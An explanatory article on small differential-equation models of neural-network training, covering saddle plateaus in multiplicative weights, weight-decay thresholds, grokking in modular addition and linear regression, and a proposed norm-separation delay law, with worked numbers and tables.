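# Small differential-equation models of grokking, emergent abilities and the onset of in-context learning

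## What are grokking, emergent abilities and in-context learning, and how can a few equations describe them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the function gives good answers. Performance doesn't always improve steadily, and grokking, emergence and in-context learning are well-known examples. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalises to questions outside that data. In emergence, an ability appears abruptly as training time, data or model size grows. In-context learning (ICL) is the use of examples in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. It often appears abruptly during training and can fade if training continues. Researchers have devised small systems of differential equations, some with only two or three variables, whose solutions have the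 same shape as the curves these networks produce.

### Training as motion downhill

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's answers are on the training data. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture a landscape with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, computes the slope at the current position and takes a small step downhill. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, each step replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. As the steps shrink towards zero, the jumps merge into continuous motion:

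$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

This idealisation, called gradient flow, turns training into a differential equation. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares it to an overdamped marble sliding down the loss landscape. Overdamped means that friction keeps the marble from building momentum, so its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. Where the landscape is almost flat, training nearly stops and the loss barely changes for a long stretch, called a plateau. The time a model spends on the plateau before the loss drops is its escape time.

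Real training differs from gradient flow in ways that can matter. It usually estimates the slope from a random sample of the data, which adds noise. Farid also points out that at practical step sizes, gradient descent sits at the edge of stability and produces sudden spikes in the loss. Any model built on gradient flow is therefore already an approximation of real training, before it makes any further simplifications.

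Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the simplest continuous version, it adds a term $-\lambda\theta$ to the equation above, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Each weight then shrinks toward zero unless the gradient of the loss offsets the decay. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the weights' overall size.

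Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or here sometimes images) and use attention to move information between positions. For each position, the network scores the other positions available to it, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes their contents in those proportions. A unit that does this is called an attention head. The scores depend on the network's weights, so training changes how much a head draws from each position.

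### The phenomena in three cases

The standard example of grokking is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

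The weights changed much less suddenly than the accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network represents each number as a rotation and adds the angles, using five frequencies of rotation. They then computed how well the network would have done at each earlier point in training with those five frequencies alone. That score started to improve thousands of epochs before the test accuracy moved, and the weight norm was falling over the same period. Weight decay removed the memorised answers only from about epoch 9,400, and then the test loss dropped. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). Computing the score requires knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that researchers typically derive such measures from the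 completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, which makes the measures more useful for explaining a jump than for forecasting one.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an example of emergence during training. Nanda and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others in which it picked up many human chess concepts in one burst, between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) lists multi-digit addition in language models among the abilities known to form abruptly as models train or grow.

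"Train or grow" covers two different cases. A differential equation in time can directly describe a curve over training time, because the curve follows one network. A curve over model size compares many finished networks, so a modeller has to specify separately how size enters the equations. Whether a jump appears can also depend on what the vertical axis measures. Large language models show abrupt jumps on many benchmarks while their prediction loss falls smoothly with size.

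The third case is a transformer that begins to use the examples in its input and later stops. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a 12-layer model eight labeled images of handwritten characters and then a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the eight examples always included the character in the ninth image. The network could therefore do equally well by looking up the label among the examples or by recalling it from its weights, which is called in-weights learning (IWL).

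Singh and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. In one, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, so that only the examples in the input could help and guessing would score 50%. In the other, they left the right character out of the examples, so that only memory could help. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared, while accuracy from memory rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. This disappearance under continued training is called transience. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

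The induction head is the circuit most often credited with in-context learning. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later head attends to a token whose record matches the current token, and copies that token. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in the training of language models with more than one layer, just as in-context learning improves sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Their evidence that the heads cause most in-context learning is strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones.

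They also measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This differs from the measure used in the handwriting experiment, so an equation that fits one may not fit the other.

### From millions of weights to a handful of numbers

Physicists describe a magnet by its magnetisation, without tracking individual atoms. Magnetisation is an example of an order parameter. For a neural network, an order parameter is one number that summarises a relevant part of the network's state, such as how strongly an attention head attends to the preceding token. A low-dimensional model consists of equations for a few such numbers and ignores the remaining detail. It is a minimal model if it keeps only the quantities thought necessary to reproduce a phenomenon.

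There is some direct evidence that a few equations could describe training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, examined the weight updates of transformers over short windows of training and found two directions that stood out from the noise in a model with 51 million weights, and three in one with 124 million. For grokking runs, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 68–83% of the variance in the path of the weights. These results are encouraging but limited. A path that drifts steadily one way would also have most of its variance in a single direction, whatever caused the drift, and knowing that the weights move in few directions is not enough to determine which equations govern the motion.

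The shapes of the curves come from a few features of the landscape, and a network with just two weights has most of them. Suppose it multiplies its input first by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct multiplier is $s$, a positive number. With the loss $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

A fixed point is a state at which every rate of change is zero, so a system that starts exactly there stays there. Every pair with $ab = s$ is a fixed point, and these pairs are the solutions. The origin, $a = b = 0$, is also a fixed point, because each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, but the network outputs nothing useful there.

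The origin is a saddle. Picture a mountain pass, where the ground rises along the ridge in both directions and falls away into the valleys on either side. A marble that comes down the ridge slows as it nears the pass, lingers on the level ground and then rolls off into one of the valleys. The equations show the same thing. Close to the origin $ab$ is negligible, so $da/dt \approx sb$ and $db/dt \approx sa$. The difference $a-b$ then decays like $e^{-st}$, which is the approach along the ridge, while the sum $a+b$ grows like $e^{st}$, which is the departure. Exponential growth from a tiny start is invisible for a long time and then quickly dominates, so the loss traces a plateau followed by a sharp drop. (When $a=b$, the product $ab$ obeys the logistic equation, the standard law of S-shaped growth.)

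Delay can also come from a separation of timescales, in which some quantities change much faster than others. In a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, a marble drops to the floor almost at once and then creeps along it. Its position across the valley is a fast variable, and its position along the floor is a slow one. After the drop, a modeller can treat the fast variable as settled and write an equation for the slow one alone. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a limiting case that resembles grokking. With vanishingly small weight decay and unlimited time, training first minimises the loss and only then reduces the weight norm, while keeping the loss at its minimum.

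Researchers disagree about how widely such models apply. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), the account of learning as movement from one saddle point to another applies most directly to early learning and simple settings. In larger networks, this movement is mixed with noise and with effects that involve very many weights at once, and grokking may be better explained there as a high-dimensional phase transition.

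### Three routes to a reduced model

One approach is to simplify the network until its equations can be solved exactly. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, the steps that let a network compute more than weighted sums. They also assumed uncorrelated inputs and a special alignment of the starting weights. The training problem then splits into independent parts, and each part obeys the two equations for $a$ and $b$ above, with $s$ now the strength of one pattern in the data. The solution is exact under these assumptions and needs no fitting, but whether it carries over to networks that break them remains open. Saxe and colleagues found that their curves reasonably approximated simulations of a nonlinear network on the same task, but warned that this probably depends on the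 problem.

Another approach keeps more of the network and proves that training never leaves a small subspace, a flat slice through the space of all weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* for a simplified two-layer transformer with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. At $D = 64$ that is about 115,000 weights. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors does not change the distribution of the data. Because of this symmetry, the average gradient cannot favour any direction, so each block of the weight matrices is restricted to one or two fixed patterns, and training can change only their strengths. Nineteen numbers therefore describe the whole network,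 however large $D$ is.

The proof only establishes the reduction to nineteen dimensions. The evidence that only three of them matter is experimental. Those three grew large and correspond exactly to the parts of an induction head, and training with the other sixteen held at zero produced very similar curves. A follow-up by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), extends the method to a broader class of tasks and obtains 28 dimensions for a two-layer model with one head per layer. It proves that a network which starts inside the subspace stays there. Experiments suggest that training also draws in networks that start outside it, such as randomly initialised ones, but no theorem yet guarantees this.

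The remaining approach is to assume the form of the equations and judge them by their results. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reduced the attention in a one-layer transformer to two order parameters, one for how sharply attention picks out the matching example and one for how much that example's label counts. They explicitly assumed that attention handles in-context learning, that the rest of the network handles memorisation, and that the outputs of the two add together. Their model reproduces the plateau, the abrupt rise and the later fading.

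In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) assumed that a network's internal representations of numbers follow gradient flow on a substitute loss that leaves out the rest of the network. From this they calculated that a network should need about 40% of the data to generalise in a small addition task, and trained networks changed behaviour at about that fraction. For the time networks took to generalise, the theory matched only the trend.

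How a model's equations were obtained determines what a matching curve can add. When an exact solution resembles a real network's curve, the mechanism in the simplified network is already certain, and the match is evidence that the simplifications did not remove anything essential. A subspace proof identifies particular patterns in the weights, and checking for them in a trained network is a much stronger test than comparing curves. When the form of the equations is assumed, the modeller often knew the curve before choosing them. Reproducing the curve shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient, but a different mechanism might have done as well, because plateaus followed by sudden drops are common in differential equations. The main support for such a model comes from predictions about something the modeller had not yet measured, as with the 40% threshold.

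For each model, we have to separate the assumptions, the quantities fitted to data and the predictions made before measurement. We also have to ask which predictions have been tested on trained networks, and with what numerical results. Where the predicted and measured curves agreed, we have to ask whether the agreement confirms the mechanism or shows only that the mechanism could have produced the measured curves.

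## Why do weights that multiply each other learn in a sudden jump?

The two-weight network from the previous section produces a plateau followed by a drop. Its equations are simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution gives the length of the plateau, the speed of the drop and the conditions under which either disappears.

### One weight and two weights

Take first a network with a single weight $a$, which training should bring to a target $s$. With the loss $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$, gradient flow gives

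$$\frac{da}{dt} = s-a, \qquad a(t) = s-(s-a_0)\,e^{-t},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. The weight moves fastest at the very beginning, when the error is largest, and slows down as it closes in. From a start near zero it covers half the distance by $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$, whatever $s$ is. There is no plateau.

In the two-weight network, the product $u = ab$ should equal $s$, and the equations for $a$ and $b$ combine into $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If the two weights start out equal and positive they stay equal, $a^2+b^2$ becomes $2u$, and

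$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}.$$

This is the logistic equation. The factor $s-u$ is the error, as before. The extra factor $u$ makes the speed of learning depend on how far the product has already grown. Each weight scales the other's updates, so small weights slow each other's learning and larger ones speed it up. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle, and argue that theorists should work out everything it can explain before turning to more complicated features of networks.

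Setting $u = s/2$ gives the half-way time:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/u_0-1)}{2s}.$$

For $s = 1$ and both weights starting at 0.01, the product starts at 0.0001 and the half-way time is about 4.6. At $t = 2.3$, the product has reached only 1% of its target and the loss has fallen by about 2%, too little to notice on a plot. The product passes 10% at about $t = 3.5$ and 90% at about $t = 5.7$. Making both starting weights a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, only doubles the half-way time to about 9.2, because that time depends on the logarithm of the starting value.

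The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in both cases, the same as for the single weight with no plateau. So at $s = 1$ the jump is no faster than ordinary learning, and multiplication adds only the wait before it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, point out that shrinking the initial weights can make the transition arbitrarily sharp. This sharpness is relative to the wait. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise, so the rise looks steeper on a plot scaled to fit the whole run.

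The sudden jump depends as much on the weights starting small as on their multiplying each other. If both weights begin at 0.5, the half-way time is about 0.55 and no plateau is visible.

### Deep linear networks

These equations come from Saxe and colleagues' 2013 work on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without nonlinearities. The product of matrices is another matrix, so a stack can only compute what a single matrix could. But it learns differently, because multiplying the matrices makes the equations for how the weights change during training nonlinear.

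We can go from matrices to single numbers with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent patterns, each with its own strength. Applying it to the correlations between inputs and desired outputs gives the strengths $s_1, s_2, \ldots$. Under the assumptions described earlier, each pattern follows its own logistic curve.

The 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues compares this with a network that has only one matrix. If each pattern starts at a small value $\epsilon$, the two-matrix network learns it in a time proportional to $\ln(s/\epsilon)/s$, and the one-matrix network in a time proportional to $\ln(s/\epsilon)$. Because of the division by $s$, the two-matrix network learns strong patterns first, while the one-matrix network learns all patterns at nearly the same time. If the two-matrix network's weights start at 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at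 time 4.6 and a pattern of strength 0.5 at time 8.5. By then the first pattern is more than 99.9% complete, so the loss falls in steps.

Their example is a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns the distinction between animals and plants before the one between birds and fish, because the first is a stronger pattern in the data. Its estimate that a salmon can fly rises while it distinguishes salmon from plants but not yet from canaries, then falls once it learns that difference too. The one-matrix network provably never shows this rise and fall. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network on similar data also separated animals from plants before finer categories, though the resemblance is in the order of learning, not in measured times.

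For linear networks, the formula also predicts the times. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, applied it to a network trained to take two angles and output 1 only if both lie in the first half of the circle. They calculated from the task that there is exactly one pattern to learn, with strength $1/(\pi\sqrt2)$, or about 0.23. The formula's only other inputs are the learning rate and the starting value, both known before training, and the predicted curve closely matched the simulated one. However, the network can only approximate the task, because a linear network cannot produce a clean yes-or-no answer.

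### Three or more factors

A third weight changes the plateau far more than the second did. Let $u = abc$ with all three weights equal to $a$. Each now obeys $da/dt = a^2(s-u)$, and since $u = a^3$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 3u^{4/3}(s-u).$$

While $u$ is still negligible, $da/dt \approx sa^2$. With two factors it was $da/dt \approx sa$, which gives exponential growth. With three factors and $s = 1$, a weight at 0.01 grows by only 1% per unit of time, and this relative rate rises only as the weight does. Integrating from $a_0$ gives an escape time of about $1/(s a_0)$, so the length of the plateau scales with $1/a_0$ instead of $\log(1/a_0)$. For $s = 1$, the three cases compare as follows.

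| Weights multiplied together | Half-way time, each weight starts at 0.01 | Half-way time, each weight starts at 0.0001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | about 10,000 | 2.0 |

The shape of the saddle explains the difference. Near the origin, the two-factor loss is roughly $\tfrac12 s^2 - s\,ab$, which curves downward along the line $a = b$, so weights close to the saddle are already on a slope. The three-factor loss is roughly $\tfrac12 s^2 - s\,abc$, which has no curvature at the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction for whole matrices, where the loss has directions of negative curvature at the origin with two layers and a highly degenerate saddle there with more. In both cases, the escape time grows without limit as the starting weights shrink to zero.

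Until recently, it was unclear whether the law holds in nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a version of it for networks with smooth nonlinearities that pass through zero, a class that includes several in common use. They let the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary size. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the escape time doesn't grow if $r = 1$, grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r = 2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. The total depth affects only a constant factor, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has the same logarithmic plateau as the two-weight model.

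Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law. For each $r$ from 1 to 6, they fitted a single constant at the smallest starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at all the other scales. Over 12 random starts per setting, the predictions agreed closely with the simulated times. This is good evidence that the scaling holds despite nonlinearity. The simulations followed idealised gradient flow on artificial targets, so they don't test the effects of noise or large step sizes. The theory also requires the answer to correlate with individual inputs. It therefore doesn't cover a task like exclusive-or (is exactly one of two switches on?), where neither switch alone gives any information about the answer.

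### Holding one factor at a useful value

If the plateau exists because small factors hold each other back, supplying one of them ready-made should remove it. Hold $b$ fixed in the two-weight network and train only $a$. The product then obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = b^2(s-u),$$

which is the single-weight equation with a different clock. At $b = 1$ the plateau is gone. The value has to be a useful one, though: with $b$ held at 0.01 the clock runs 10,000 times slower, and learning becomes a long crawl without any jump. With three factors, holding one at 1 leaves the two-factor equation for the others, and the half-way time from a start of 0.01 falls from 99 to 4.6. In the terms of Rawal and DeWeese, each factor held at a useful size lowers $r$ by one.

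The product model predicts what should happen to the plateau when someone intervenes on one of the parts. Experiments that clamp components of an induction head use this reasoning. Observing a learning curve without intervening cannot test the prediction.

Starting with one factor much larger than the other has much the same effect without any intervention. Under gradient flow, $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If $a$ starts at 10 and $b$ at 0.01, with $s = 1$, then $b$ only has to grow to about 0.1, and $a$ barely moves. Nam and colleagues describe the same behaviour in linear networks with very unequal layers. The layer with larger weights stays nearly fixed while the other learns, and the dynamics become those of a single layer. Depth therefore produces a plateau only if the factors all start small.

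### A threshold from weight decay

Weight decay of strength $k$ subtracts $ka$ from $da/dt$ and $kb$ from $db/dt$. For two equal factors the equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-k-u).$$

This is the old equation with $s-k$ in place of $s$, so decay has the same effect as weakening the pattern by $k$. The product settles at $s-k$ instead of $s$ and takes longer to get there. With $s = 1$ and a start of 0.01, the half-way time rises from 4.6 without decay to 8.5 at $k = 0.5$ and about 35 at $k = 0.9$. When $k$ exceeds $s$, the bracket is negative from the start, so the product shrinks to zero and the network learns nothing. A single weight has no such threshold, because it settles at $s/(1+k)$, which is smaller than $s$ but never zero.

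A network with many patterns has a separate threshold for each one. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked this out for linear networks of any depth. As the decay gets stronger, the network loses its patterns one at a time, starting with the weakest. With one hidden layer, each pattern shrinks continuously to zero, as $s-k$ does. With more hidden layers, each pattern drops abruptly from a finite size to zero.

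The three-factor equation shows where the abruptness comes from. With decay, each weight obeys $da/dt = a^2(s-a^3)-ka$. When $a$ is small enough, the decay term is larger than the learning term, because it shrinks in proportion to $a$ while the learning term shrinks with $a^2$. Any amount of decay therefore drives sufficiently small weights to zero. With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.05$, a good solution exists at $u \approx 0.95$, which weights reach if they start at 0.1 but not if they start at 0.01. The threshold is near $k/s$. Above $k \approx 0.47$ the good solution disappears, which agrees with the general formula for the critical decay strength in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026).

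The trap is permanent under exact gradient flow, but the noise of ordinary training can let a network escape. In simulations by Ersoy and Wiesner, a three-layer linear network placed in such a trap got out after about 5,500 epochs, while a randomly initialised one needed about 10 to reach the same solution.

### Abilities that need several components at once

The scalar product is a stand-in for a more general situation, in which a network does well only if several of its parts are close to right at the same time. A slightly richer toy task has the network learn a whole table of numbers as the product of two lists. Let the target be the matrix $\mathbf{c}\mathbf{d}^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $c_i d_j$, and let the network's guess be $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{y}^{\top}$. If each list has 100 entries, that makes 200 weights. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

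$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{c}\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}) - \mathbf{x}\,|\mathbf{y}|^2,$$

and a mirror-image equation for $\mathbf{y}$. In 100 dimensions a random $\mathbf{x}$ is almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{c}$, so nearly all of it points in useless directions. The second term shrinks that useless part, and the loss falls a little. What remains is the component $p$ of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{c}$ and the component $q$ of $\mathbf{y}$ along $\mathbf{d}$. Writing $s$ for the product of the lengths of $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, they obey exactly the equations of the two-weight network, with $p$ and $q$ in place of $a$ and $b$. Simulated loss curves have the expected shape: an early dip, a plateau, then a fall.

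The plateau depends on the rank of the target, which is the number of such products that must be added together to build it. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, a rank-10 target gave a longer plateau than a rank-1 target. At rank 100, the maximum, the plateau vanished, and the loss fell exponentially at first and then followed a power law. A task can therefore consist entirely of products and still show no S-curve. One reason is that 100 random vectors already span the whole space, so some combination of them points towards every part of the target from the start and there is a gradient to follow. Another is that the model learns the parts at different times, so many small jumps add up to one smooth curve. The first effect would shorten the wait for each part as the rank rises, so the longer plateau at rank 10 presumably comes from the second.

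The pattern partly survives changes to the training rule. Weight decay prolongs the early phase in which the useless components shrink. The derivation does not hold for Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, because training no longer follows the slope directly. Under Adam, the curves still kept their shape at low rank, but at rank 100 the plateau came back, which the gradient-flow equations do not explain. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, produced two plateaus at rank 2. All these checks come from a handful of informal runs, and the random seed can change how bumpy a curve looks.

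An attention head is a natural candidate for this kind of learning because it contains four matrices. Two determine which positions the head attends to, and the other two determine what it copies from them. Three correct matrices are of little use if the fourth is noise. A simulation of a simplified head with rank-2 matrices showed a long plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss. If the four matrices behaved like four equal scalar factors starting at $a_0 = 0.01$, with $s = 1$, the wait would be about $1/(2a_0^2)$, or 5,000 units of time. That figure is only an illustration. The simulated head left out the step that converts attention scores into shares, its loss function was artificial, and the matrices of a real transformer need not start small.

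## Does the slow shrinking of weights explain grokking?

A saddle delays the fall of the training loss, but in grokking that loss has already fallen, so the delay in generalization must have another cause. One candidate is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the network has fitted its training data.

### Grokking in linear regression

In linear regression with weight decay, which statisticians call ridge regression, this account is exact. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with two weights that add instead of multiplying. The network outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and should learn to add two numbers, so the right weights are $w_1=w_2=1$. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$ and weight decay $k$, gradient flow gives

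$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (2-w_1-w_2)-kw_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (2-w_1-w_2)-kw_2.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them. The sum $p=w_1+w_2$ and the difference $q=w_1-w_2$ obey

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2(2-p)-kp, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -kq.$$

The training example constrains only the sum. The difference is an unseen direction because changing it does not affect the training loss. Only weight decay acts on it, so it shrinks as $e^{-kt}$.

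If the weights start at −1 and 1, as in Musat's example, and $k=0.01$, the squared training error drops below 0.01 at about $t=1.5$. By then the weights are close to 0 and 2, so the network roughly doubles its second input, which is right for 1 + 1 but wrong for almost everything else. If the test inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average squared test error is $\tfrac12[(p-2)^2+q^2]$, which is about $2e^{-2kt}$ once the sum is right. It doesn't drop below 0.01 until $t=\ln(200)/(2k)\approx 265$. With $k=0.001$, that happens at about $t=2{,}650$, while fitting the training example still takes until about $t=1.5$. Without weight decay, the test error levels off at 2.

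So a network can generalise late without a saddle or a second layer. But the example doesn't explain a sudden drop in test error. The error halves every 35 units of time from the start, and the curve looks like a plateau and a drop only on the logarithmic time axis that papers on grokking commonly use. Decay leads to the right rule here only because that rule has the smallest weights of those that fit the training data. If the task were to double the first number, the inputs 1 and 1 would still give 2, so the weights would still end near 1 and 1, which would be wrong.

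In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the same thing happens in linear regression with many more features than examples. Each step multiplies the unseen part of the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size (learning rate) and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The seen part converges at a rate determined by the data. With 100 examples, 1,000 features, a step size of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001, their formulas imply that the model fits the training data by about step 1,500 (using a standard estimate of how strongly random data constrain the weights) and generalises no earlier than about step 12,000. When they varied the weight decay, the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, the measured times followed the formulas, including the proportionality to $1/\lambda$.

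In these experiments, however, a model that always outputs zero would have an error of about 0.001, a tenth of Xu and colleagues' threshold for generalisation. The model takes a long time to lose its random starting weights, but it does not have to discover a rule to meet the threshold. The same applies to their tests on nonlinear networks with both layers training, because the target there was the zero function.

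### Why the generalising solution might have smaller weights

Grokking modular addition requires more than the decay of a network's starting weights. In *Omnigrok* (2023), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark extended the norm account to networks that learn this task. They proposed that a network can fit its training data at a wide range of weight norms but generalises only at moderate ones. On this account, a network that memorises at a large norm generalises only after weight decay has brought the norm down, which takes time proportional to $1/\lambda$.

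In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a reason why the generalising solution should have the smaller norm. A circuit that memorises needs extra weight for every training example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough data, the rule-computing circuit gives the right answers higher scores per unit of weight norm, so weight decay favours it. The network generalises late because it learns this circuit more slowly.

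Their account predicted behaviour that nobody had reported. There should be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on less data than that. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal and called it ungrokking. Near the critical amount they also found semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late and only part of the way. This is good evidence that weight decay determines which of the two solutions the network learns, but the account gives no formula for the length of the delay.

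Musat worked out that in the meantime, if $k$ is small, the network slides along the surface of weight settings with zero training loss, in whichever direction reduces the weight norm fastest. Such a surface exists when the network has more weights than there are constraints from the data. In the two-weight example it is the line $w_1+w_2=2$. Close to the surface, the slope of the loss points almost straight back towards it. At a small distance $d$ the slope is proportional to $d$, but its component along the surface is at most proportional to $d^2$. Weight decay pulls the network off the surface until the slope balances it, at a distance proportional to $k$. Along the surface, the push from the loss is then at most of order $k^2$, while the push from decay is of order $k$, so for small $k$ decay sets the direction of motion.

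Musat's proof assumes squared error, a smooth network, gradient flow and vanishingly small weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved a very similar result at about the same time, in *A theoretical framework for grokking* (2025). Xu and colleagues point out that this second proof does not show that the network generalises badly when it reaches the surface, or well when it reaches the lowest norm. Musat's theorem does not show this either, so the evidence for the link to generalisation comes from experiments.

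The most informative of these is a simulation of addition modulo 37. Musat simulated only the first layer of a two-layer network and assumed that the second layer was always optimal for the current first layer, so the training loss was zero from the first step. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The network's representations of the numbers formed circles, as they do in trained networks that grok this task. Musat did not fit the equations to any grokking curve, but the simulation shows that reducing the norm can build the generalising structure while the training loss stays at zero. In small networks with both layers training normally, the updates aligned best with the predicted direction during the grokking phase.

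### A formula for the delay

If weight decay were the only influence after memorisation, each step would multiply every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the squared weight norm $V$ by about $e^{-2\eta\lambda}$. Falling from its value at memorisation, $V_{\text{mem}}$, to its value after grokking, $V_{\text{post}}$, would then take

$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

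steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed this relation in March 2026. Their version leaves out the 2, which comes from squaring the norm, and a paper by the same group in May restores it.

They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 at a learning rate of 0.001, with ten random starts for each of eight strengths of weight decay. To compare the strengths, they multiplied each delay by $\lambda$ and divided it by the logarithm of the norm ratio. Simple contraction predicts that this adjusted time is $1/(2\eta)=500$ at every strength. (Without the 2, the prediction is 1,000.) All ten networks grokked at each of four strengths:

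| Weight decay | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Predicted adjusted time | Measured adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 500 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 500 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 500 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 500 | 434 |

The measurements are within 25% of 500 over a tenfold range of weight decay, though they fall steadily while the formula predicts a constant. But $V_{\text{post}}$ comes from the same runs after they had grokked, so the comparison is a consistency check and could not have forecast when a network would grok.

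Even as a consistency check, this comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it is. In ten further runs at weight decay 1, the squared norm started at about 3,700 and shrank towards a final value near 300, at a rate of 0.0014 per step where simple contraction gives 0.002. The average delay was 1,000 steps, so the squared norm would still have been around 1,100 when the networks grokked, nearly four times its final value. The norm shrank more slowly than the formula assumes, but the networks grokked before it had finished shrinking, so the two errors partly cancelled.

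The formula greatly underestimates the delay in the two-weight example. $V$ falls from 4 to 2, so with $k=0.01$ the formula gives $\ln 2/2k\approx 35$, against the 265 calculated above. It assumes that all of $V$ shrinks exponentially, but the part that fits the training data has to stay. The norm approaches its final value more and more slowly, and a stricter test of generalisation requires it to get closer to that value.

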